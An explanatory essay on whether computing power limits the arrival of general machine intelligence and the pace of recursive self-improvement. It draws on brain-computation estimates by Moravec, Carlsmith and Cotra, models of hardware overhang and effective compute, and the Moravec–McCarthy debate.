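# Is computing power a bottleneck for general machine intelligence and recursive self-improvement?

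## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Computing power is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. AI companies use it to train their systems, test new ideas and run the finished products, and systems that get more of it generally perform better. General machine intelligence means software that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of computing power delays its arrival. They also disagree about what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. More hardware might make that process run faster, or better programs alone might be enough.

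### Two questions with separate answers

People often treat the two disagreements as one because an old argument for early machine intelligence combines them. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute versions of it to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. In this argument, hardware more powerful than a human brain becomes cheap within a few decades, programmers probably work out the software within two decades after that, and human-level AI therefore probably arrives before 2060. In many versions, human-level AI then sets off an explosion of further progress. Critics usually dispute the step about software, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it.

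Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, compared what happens if hardware is the bottleneck for AI with what happens if, as critics argue, ideas are. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system appears on the largest machine that any project can afford. Little computing power is left for more copies, and self-improvement can go no faster than new hardware arrives. If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers search, and by the time they succeed there is far more of it than one human-level system needs. Forecasters call this surplus a hardware overhang. The developer could use it to run many copies at once, or a faster or bigger version, so Sandberg expected a sudden explosion. In this case, hardware has little effect on when human-level AI arrives but a large effect on what happens next.

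Conversely, hardware could determine when the first system able to do AI research arrives and then matter much less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers AI systems that improve AI software on a constant stock of chips. If the first system able to do AI research needs every chip its developer owns, but then finds a way to get the same performance from a tenth of them, the developer has gained the equivalent of ten times the hardware without buying any.

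Sandberg's hardware-limited case leaves this possibility out. It also assumes that a machine just big enough to produce a human-level AI is just big enough to run one, but modern systems take far more computation to train than to run. Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Answering the question about arrival therefore helps less with the question about pace than the 2010 argument implied.

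### Compute, efficiency and their product

Researchers shorten "computing power" to "compute". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that the word can mean computing resources in general, a measure of how many calculations a processor performs, or the chips themselves. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine does it. As of early 2026, the largest training runs had probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A chip that performed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP every second without pause would need about 3,000 years to do that much work, and 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days.

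Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that compute, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

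That measure tracks the decline in resources needed to do what an older system could already do, but it captures little about techniques that make new abilities possible. Eth and Davidson therefore separate efficiency improvements from capability improvements. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, because a developer who can train the old model with fewer resources can also use the savings to train a larger model with new abilities.

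Effective compute puts chips and algorithms on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer trains on ten times as many chips for the same length of time, and better algorithms triple the efficiency, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Under this formula, the developer should get the same result as from thirty times as many chips running the old algorithms. This treats hardware and algorithms as interchangeable, a convenient simplification that may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithmic gains have so far been larger at large scales of compute. If so, a developer who gets the new algorithms without the extra chips gains less than a factor of three.

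*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the amount of research work that AI systems do when run on a given stock of chips, measured in human researchers. Because the term has more than one meaning, two estimates of how fast "effective compute" grows can differ without contradicting each other.

### What the compute is for

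The final training run produces the model that a company releases. It uses many chips for months, about three for a new leading model according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes that run as only the last step. Before it, companies test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. The computing power used for this earlier work is called experimental compute.

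Running a trained model is called inference. Companies use inference to answer customers' requests, and Epoch AI's reading of press reports is that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on it in 2025, compared with about $4.1 billion on research and training compute. Models that write research code or propose experiments also run on inference compute, so the number of chips available for this work determines how many automated researchers can work at once. Extra inference compute can also improve each answer, since current models do better on hard problems when they generate more intermediate steps. A system's capability therefore depends partly on how much compute it uses after training.

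A shortage of compute has a different effect in each of these jobs. A developer without enough for a large final run cannot turn good ideas into a frontier model, however many small tests have succeeded. A developer with plenty for final runs may still keep researchers waiting to run experiments. A company could own a model that does excellent research yet be able to run only a few hundred copies of it. Companies can move chips from one job to another, so each shortage is partly a choice, but this leaves less compute for the first job. For example, moving chips from experiments to automated researchers provides more researchers but fewer tests for them to learn from.

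This distinction limits what any single result can prove. For instance, Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, and the paper states that it does not address when a lack of training or experimental compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

### From Good's argument to self-sustaining acceleration

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that those machines would set off an explosion of intelligence that left human intelligence far behind.

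That argument doesn't mention hardware; the explosion rests only on the claim that better designers make better designers. Elsewhere in the paper, Good imagined a machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need a huge number of parts working in parallel. He guessed that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He also thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

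Cunningham and colleagues object that the conclusion may not follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run short of an input that greater intelligence cannot quickly supply. In either case, machines could keep designing better machines, with each round taking longer than the one before.

Later writers called the process recursive self-improvement, but Cunningham and colleagues complain that they have used the phrase inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes most technologies. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, and still others require that the improvement accelerate. The most useful definition is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems that then do the next round, with separate names for the stronger claims. The table adapts the definitions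 of Cunningham and colleagues and adds "software intelligence explosion", a term Eth and Davidson use.

| Term | Meaning | Does progress have to keep speeding up? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to the system tomorrow | No |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the next round | No |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements at least as good as human researchers' at equal cost | No |
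| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to make AI progress accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips | Yes |
| Software intelligence explosion | AI progress accelerates through better software alone, on constant hardware | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion (strict sense) | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Yes, without limit |

The strict sense describes how an equation behaves, and nobody expects a literal infinity. Many writers, including Eth and Davidson, use "intelligence explosion" for any period of very fast and accelerating progress.

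A hypothetical example shows what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Suppose staff and chips stay constant and algorithmic efficiency first doubles in twelve months. If the next two doublings take nine months and then seven, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If they take sixteen and then twenty-one, the feedback loop exists but is too weak to keep progress from slowing. If AI tools cut the doubling time from twelve months to six and it stays at six, research has become twice as fast. This is easy to mistake for self-sustaining acceleration, which would require the doubling time to keep falling.

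The loop can also include hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Both are slower than the software loop, because factories need many months to adopt a new chip design and produce a stock of it, and a new factory takes years to build. But these loops would increase computing power instead of leaving it fixed, so a software loop too weak to accelerate on its own could still be part of a larger loop that does.

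### What counts as a bottleneck

In this dispute, a bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the result no matter how much of the other inputs is added. For example, if a laboratory has 100 chips and every worthwhile test uses ten of them for a day, it can run ten tests a day. Once it has enough researchers to design ten good tests a day, adding more researchers, human or automated, achieves nothing.

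Real laboratories have some room to adapt, since extra researchers could choose tests more carefully, shrink them, or stop bad ones early. Economists measure how far such adjustments can go with the elasticity of substitution, a number that is below 1 when inputs mainly complement each other and above 1 when one can largely replace the other. Eth and Davidson name two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion on constant hardware: the limited number of experiments that can run in parallel, and the months it takes to train each new generation. They reply to both that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips might support more tests and faster training as the software improves. One of the main disputes is whether these gains can keep up with the growing demand for tests.

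Compute can be useful without being a bottleneck. More chips could speed up research even if researchers had good ways to manage without them. A bottleneck can also leave room for enormous change, as it would if a shortage of chips kept research from going more than ten times as fast as it does today. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, namely high-quality data and, if AI systems lack the judgement to pick good research directions, human labour.

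### The kinds of evidence

- Arguments from uncertainty start from how little anyone knows about the computation that general intelligence needs. They can show which way extra hardware shifts the odds, though not by how much or by what date.
- Growth models borrow equations from the economics of innovation. What they can establish is which quantities decide whether progress accelerates, and what follows from given values. The values have to come from somewhere else.
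- The historical record supplies growth rates for algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips. Since all of these rose together, it is hard to tell from the record alone which one did the work.
- Experiments can separate the causes by changing compute and leaving the rest alone. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, and concede that this would be expensive. Cheaper experiments use small models, whose results may not carry over to large ones.
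- Measurements inside AI companies come closest to the thing itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmark scores are a weak substitute, because benchmarks mainly test software engineering and leave out much of the rest of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. They recommend tracking how companies divide their compute and how researchers spend their time, along with staff surveys, which record what people believe about their own productivity.
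- Forecasts gather informed judgement on matters that no data cover yet. They mostly draw on the evidence above, so agreement among forecasters adds less than it seems to.

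## Why uncertainty about the computation required favours more hardware

Nobody knows how much training compute general machine intelligence requires. Today's algorithms might achieve it with the next tenfold increase in compute, or they might need more than anyone could ever afford. This uncertainty is an argument for more hardware because, whatever the requirement is, a developer with more compute is at least as likely to meet it.

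### The argument and its arithmetic

Let R be the smallest amount of training compute that would produce general machine intelligence with current algorithms. A forecaster who doesn't know R can still judge how likely it is to lie at or below any given amount C. Call that probability F(C):

F(C) = probability that R ≤ C

F never falls as C grows, so more hardware either raises the chance of success or leaves it unchanged. If 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would be enough, 10<sup>28</sup> would be too, because a developer with too many chips can leave some idle.

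Suppose a forecaster thinks that R, the computation required, lies between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP and considers each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Each of the ten factors then has a probability of 0.1. A developer with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP has covered three of them and so has a 0.3 chance of having enough. Ten times more compute would raise that chance to 0.4.

Now suppose the forecaster moves half of this belief to the view that existing hardware is sufficient but researchers lack some idea about how to use it. If that view is right, more chips won't help until someone has the idea. Only the remaining half of the belief covers the range, so the same tenfold increase adds 0.05.

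| Training compute available | Chance of success, belief spread evenly | Chance of success, half of belief on "ideas are missing" |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP | 1.00 | 0.50 |

So the argument proves that extra hardware cannot hurt the chance of success, but not that hardware is the bottleneck. How strongly it favours more hardware depends on how much probability lies just above the amount of computation already available. A forecaster who was 60% sure that the computation required, R, lay between 10<sup>27</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> would have a strong reason to buy chips. A forecaster who spread their probability evenly over twenty factors of ten would gain only 0.05 from each tenfold increase, compared with 0.1 if they spread it over ten. Greater uncertainty can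 therefore weaken the case for more hardware.

Each failed attempt also changes these probabilities. Suppose a developer makes a serious attempt with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and doesn't succeed. With evenly spread belief, seven factors of ten remain, and the chance that the next tenfold increase is enough rises from 0.10 to about 0.14. With half of belief on missing ideas, that chance rises only from 0.05 to about 0.06, and the probability that ideas are missing, as sceptics argue, grows from 50% to 59%.

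The claim that more hardware cannot hurt also assumes that everything else stays the same. A company that lays off its researchers to pay for chips could easily end up with a lower chance of success.

### What better algorithms do to the distribution

The same reasoning applies to better algorithms. If researchers find a way to do everything with a tenth of the compute, R and its whole distribution fall by a factor of ten. In the example, the distribution then runs from 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, and the developer with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP has a 0.4 chance of success, the same as if it had bought ten times as many chips. If E is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the forecaster drew up the distribution, the chance of success is F(C × E), where C × E is effective compute.

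If the obstacle is a missing idea, no affordable amount of compute is enough with current algorithms, but existing compute is enough once somebody has the idea. The chance of success then jumps, whereas steady improvements in efficiency would raise it gradually.

### How much computing the brain does

The even spread in the example is arbitrary. Forecasters who wanted a better basis for their spread started from the human brain, the only general intelligence they knew of, and asked how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same work.

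Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had argued since a 1976 essay that AI lacked computing power, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions a second (Moravec, 1998, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain. His earlier estimate, recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, was ten times lower because he had scaled up by the number of neurons rather than by size.

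He checked the figure against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at about one-thirtieth efficiency on chess. This is a weak check, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach this power in the 2020s, and they did. A gaming graphics card on sale in January 2023 could perform about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. The software did not follow automatically, as critics of the hardware argument had warned.

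The most thorough estimate came from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written while he was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The one he trusted most counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

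Carlsmith's other methods were to scale up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate (as Moravec had done), to set an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the physics of computation, and to look at how much information the brain moves around. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be required. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. All the figures assume the right software and enough memory. They are estimates of how much computation would be enough, which is easier to establish than how much is necessary.

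Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that less computation is needed. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives 75% odds that the 2023 gaming card could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once people had known for a few years how to build one. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals, takes the low end for the number of synapses and how often they fire, and allows 1 FLOP per signal. That gives at most 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. He argues that even this is too high, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could run it directly without imitating neurons.

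Byrnes gives the example of a games console from 1990 with a 3-megahertz processor. A programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour perfectly on a computer a thousand times faster, while rougher imitations had played the same games well on ordinary 1990s machines. Byrnes thinks a similar shortcut could reduce the computation needed to match the brain by a factor of 100, though he admits that he gives no justification for the number.

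Memory may be the weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, more than the card's own memory can hold, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories, one of whom had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI forecasting, objected that the card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. He estimated that running a brain model that way would take 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, and about 100 cards just to move the data fast enough. Byrnes doubts that the brain's wiring saves so much computation. He roughly calculates that the 2020 language model GPT-3 did about ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain's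 language areas do.

Estimates still differ by orders of magnitude. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, 3,000 times his upper limit. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a blog post, took published estimates ranging from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> and calculated that running such a system at 2015 prices would cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour.

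### From running a mind to training one

All these figures are for the speed needed to run a finished system, whereas R is the total computation needed to train it. One image-recognition program that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. By 2022, a single high-end chip could do about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's central figure for a whole brain. If running a finished system were the only difficulty, hardware would have stopped being a bottleneck years ago.

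Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, built on his work to estimate the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute would train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using the algorithms of 2020. For most of her estimates she used a formula that, in simplified terms, reads:

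training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

She was most uncertain about the middle term, which she called the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. The horizon may be as short as a second for predicting the next word, but it might be months or years for learning a whole new skill.

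In a rough calculation with her central figures, a model performs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each second of experience and has 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If it needs one data point per parameter, training takes 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP when each data point lasts one second, and a million times as much when each lasts a million seconds, or about twelve days.

Cotra therefore treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses. She added three others, which base the requirement on a human lifetime, the human genome and all of evolution. The table combines her probabilities with the medians in Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her work.

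| Hypothesis | What sets the training compute | Median (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, up to 17 minutes per data point | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
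| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the hypotheses predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts from a brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. The evolution figure assumes 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any moment, each with the brain of a tiny worm, over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

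She also corrected for past failures to build a transformative model, as in the example above. In 2019 DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much compute could produce a transformative model, some company would already have made one. She set the probability that less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would be enough to zero, and reduced the probability of requirements between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon one, but changed the others very little.

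To turn requirements into dates, she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on one training run could eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's output. According to Epoch AI, this gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff later started from the same kind of distribution over requirements.

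### The old estimates beside the models of 2026

By early 2026 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is more than 100 times Cotra's unadjusted lifetime figure and about a millionth of her short-horizon median. But her distribution assumes 2020 algorithms, and she expected later ones to lower it. If algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate from GPT-2, it rose about 240-fold from 2020 to 2026. Cotra's own assumption implies a gain of only four- to eightfold. On the faster estimate, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2026 was equivalent to about 2.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, slightly more than the lifetime median and about 1/4,000 of the short-horizon median.

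Effective compute is only a rough measure, but the conversion does show that algorithms moved the distribution much faster than Cotra assumed.

The comparison's implications for R depend on how close one thinks the models are to being transformative. If they fall well short, Cotra's reasoning about AlphaStar applies to them. Developers have now tried amounts of computation up to about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms, so more of the remaining probability belongs on larger amounts or on missing ideas. If the models are close, the low estimates of R were nearly right and long horizons matter less than she feared.

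Models trained with about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can write research code and propose experiments, which counts against the evolution hypothesis. By Cotra's figures, that much training equals about ten seconds of the computation in evolving nervous systems. Cotra had made the same argument about AlphaStar, whose training used less than one second's worth, to explain why she doubted that anyone would need more computation than evolution used.

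### Hardware beyond the minimum

F measures only whether a developer has enough hardware. In *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017), AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasting, considered what more hardware would add. It started from a system that does a human's work and costs as much to run as a human. If doubling the hardware more than doubles the performance, a developer who spends twice as much gets more than two humans' worth of work, and one who spends 64 times as much might get a system almost incomparably better at thinking.

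In that case, big machines would also have been worth their cost earlier. A system that cost as much as a thousand people and did their work could have appeared before anyone could run one human-level system for the cost of one person. But if the first software that works needs only a little hardware, its owner could scale it up at once and go from having no working system to having a strongly superhuman one.

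How large the returns to hardware look also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. On the IQ scale the return is poor, since each further 20 points requires twice as much additional hardware as the last. But a mind 20 points above the cleverest human might solve problems that thousands of scientists have failed to solve. AI Impacts had not investigated how performance would scale with hardware. It suggested looking at existing software and at how intelligence varies with brain size among people and across species.

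### Hardware overhang

Extra hardware has the largest effect after the breakthrough if software was the missing piece, because the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described has had time to build up. Salamon (2011), writing at the Singularity Institute, noted that, unlike software, a brain cannot be moved to faster hardware.

Suppose that running one human-level system takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central figure. A company with 100,000 chips of that speed could run 100,000 copies on the day its software first worked. If the software came later, when the company had a thousand times as much computing power, it could run 100 million. But if one system needed 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, the original 100,000 chips could run only one copy. Uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs therefore makes it uncertain how abrupt the arrival of human-level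 AI would be.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg gave reasons to take seriously the possibility that software, rather than hardware, limits progress. Since 1970, computing hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another, so ten thousand researchers probably could not do in one year what a thousand could do in ten. If so, progress would be slow and unpredictable until the last insight arrived. He found it hard to make a coherent argument for a transition that was both late and smooth. He wrote before anyone had trained large neural networks on thousands of chips, and the following sixteen years gave him much less reason to think that hardware contributes little. His reasoning about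 what would follow if the insights came after the hardware does not depend on whether hardware has contributed little so far.

For a forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that necessary ideas are missing, buying chips now raises the chance of success by half as much as in the worked example. If ideas are missing, the chips add to the overhang, the surplus of computing power available when someone has those ideas, and make the change that follows more abrupt.

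Uncertainty about the computation required means that extra chips make general machine intelligence more likely by any given date, but not that an earlier date is desirable. Sandberg thought a sudden transition would be dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the systems safe, and developers would be tempted to cut corners to gain the advantage of being first. He therefore considered deliberately slowing the improvement of chips, though he doubted that anyone would want to. He also considered removing the software limits early, before a large surplus of computing power could build up, but thought this would be very hard.

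Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar case for speed in 2023, suggesting that an earlier arrival would probably mean a slower takeoff because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes thinks it is too late for this argument, because if a gaming card is enough to run a human-level system, the overhang already exists in the chips in homes and data centres all over the world.

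## Whether basic research needs much computation

If general machine intelligence depends on an idea no one has had yet, more chips bring it closer only if they help someone find that idea. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of AI research, doubted that they would. In this view, such ideas come from thinking, which needs little computing power, so a shortage of computing power would hold back products but leave basic research largely unaffected.

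### The case for thinking

The view dates back to *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the field. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to imitate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of those computers.

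McCarthy (2007) still thought so half a century later, writing in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In his view, if a computer needs an enormous amount of calculation to match a person, its designers haven't understood how the person does it. Human chess players, for example, divide a position into parts and analyse them separately, which chess programs of the time couldn't do. McCarthy thought Deep Blue made up for this by doing many millions of times as much computation.

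McCarthy also thought the missing ideas might be simple and still take centuries to find. In the recorded talk *AI will be simple*, he imagined the textbook that finally explains artificial intelligence, and said the hardest part to write would be why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which Boole invented 150 years later. Boole did not invent predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some". The example supports McCarthy's point because none of these steps required a machine.

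Minsky's statements about hardware vary more. In a 1990 interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he expected desktop computers to reach ten billion operations a second between 2000 and 2010, and said he wouldn't be surprised if that were enough to do everything a brain does. He thought the software might take another ten or twenty years. His hardware figure is a ten-thousandth of Moravec's later estimate for the brain. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* reports that by about 2007 Minsky kept insisting that existing processing power was adequate. The best personal computers had passed ten billion operations a second by then, so this second-hand report fits what he said in 1990.

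He told Discover magazine in 2007 that in three to five years, five good programmers could probably build the thinking machine he had designed. In a 2010 interview, NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he blamed slow progress on disappearing research jobs and on colleagues who each looked for one magic method. More recently, according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that human-level AI at human speed needs ridiculously little compute.

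Most of these are claims about how much hardware a finished program would need, but a claim about basic research has to be about how much hardware researchers need to find the program. Even if a program exists that would have made a 1977 computer intelligent, researchers might not have been able to find it with only a 1977 computer to try things on.

### Moravec's reply, and McCarthy's reply to Moravec

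Moravec argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak. He estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard machine in his laboratory, needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation. A second estimate, based on the number of neurons and how fast they can change state, also gave a factor of about a million.

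He compared AI with flight. An aircraft with a weak engine is very hard to build, but with a strong enough engine even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers learn aerodynamics fastest by experimenting with bad aeroplanes. More computing power would likewise let researchers test rival schemes against each other instead of searching for efficient methods that might not exist. He expected the results to improve the researchers' own tools, so that crude programs would soon be "busily contributing to their own improvement". This early argument that hardware speeds up recursive self-improvement depends on using the hardware to run experiments.

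McCarthy, who ran the laboratory where Moravec was a student, answered within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this simply false.

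He also used Moravec's own arithmetic to argue that slow hardware delays a result but doesn't prevent it. A thousand visual operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and a newer machine could do them in nine hours. So if Moravec really knew how to solve vision by brute force, he could demonstrate it on one picture now.

This objection is strong against anyone who claims to have the method already, but much weaker against someone who is still looking for it. If each picture takes two days, a researcher can process only about 200 in a year of non-stop computing, and has to divide those among all the methods worth trying. McCarthy, the best-known defender of the counterview, seems to have seen this, because he concedes in the same comments that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase.

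Moravec was also too optimistic. He thought a million dollars would buy human-equivalent hardware within about ten years, and he expected success to follow more easily than it did. According to the Foresight Institute, he later explained that a slump in funding had kept the computing power available to AI researchers roughly constant through the 1970s and 1980s.

The same article adds that scarce computing also affected which ideas people had. Researchers favoured methods that ran quickly on the computers they owned, and put much effort into optimising programs that weren't intelligent. If that is right, even the thinking behind the research depended on the available computers, because people think about what they can try.

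Moravec later narrowed the disagreement. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he conceded that for reasoning, it can seem plausible that existing hardware is enough and only the concepts are missing. He called the same view preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, described two extremes, one where the brain uses easy algorithms and one where it relies on deep algorithmic secrets, and put most of the possibilities in between.

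The best-known modern version of Moravec's position is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error machine learning. Sutton points to a pattern in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built their own understanding of the task into their programs, which helped only for a while. Eventually a more general method based on search or learning overtook those programs by using far more computation.

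Go is a particularly useful test because McCarthy had written about it beforehand. In 2007 he called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and thought they needed to divide the board into parts, as people do. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using a large search and neural networks trained on millions of positions. Its designers had not programmed in a theory of how people divide the board.

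Sutton's pattern doesn't show that ideas are unimportant, though. Search guided by a learned network is an idea, and chips alone would not have produced it. His examples are also methods already known to have succeeded. Many other general methods have received more computation and still failed, and his examples offer little help in recognising a successful method in advance.

### Having an idea and learning that it works

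Minsky ran into this problem himself. In the early 1950s he built one of the first machines that learned with a network of artificial neurons. He told WGBH that it learned quickly at first, then more and more slowly as it filled up. In a 1981 magazine profile, quoted in *Marvin Minsky*, a collection of his remarks, he recalled thinking that either large networks were a bad idea or he would need thousands or millions of neurons, and he couldn't afford to build a machine that large. He therefore couldn't test the idea, which most people didn't take seriously until thirty years later.

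Researchers understood most of the method behind deep learning long before it succeeded. Danny Hillis, who designed a massively parallel computer in the 1980s, recalls in a Computer History Museum interview (2024) that researchers knew the training algorithms and knew that a network needed several layers, but training was too slow. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image, to read handwritten digits, but most computer-vision researchers kept using other methods.

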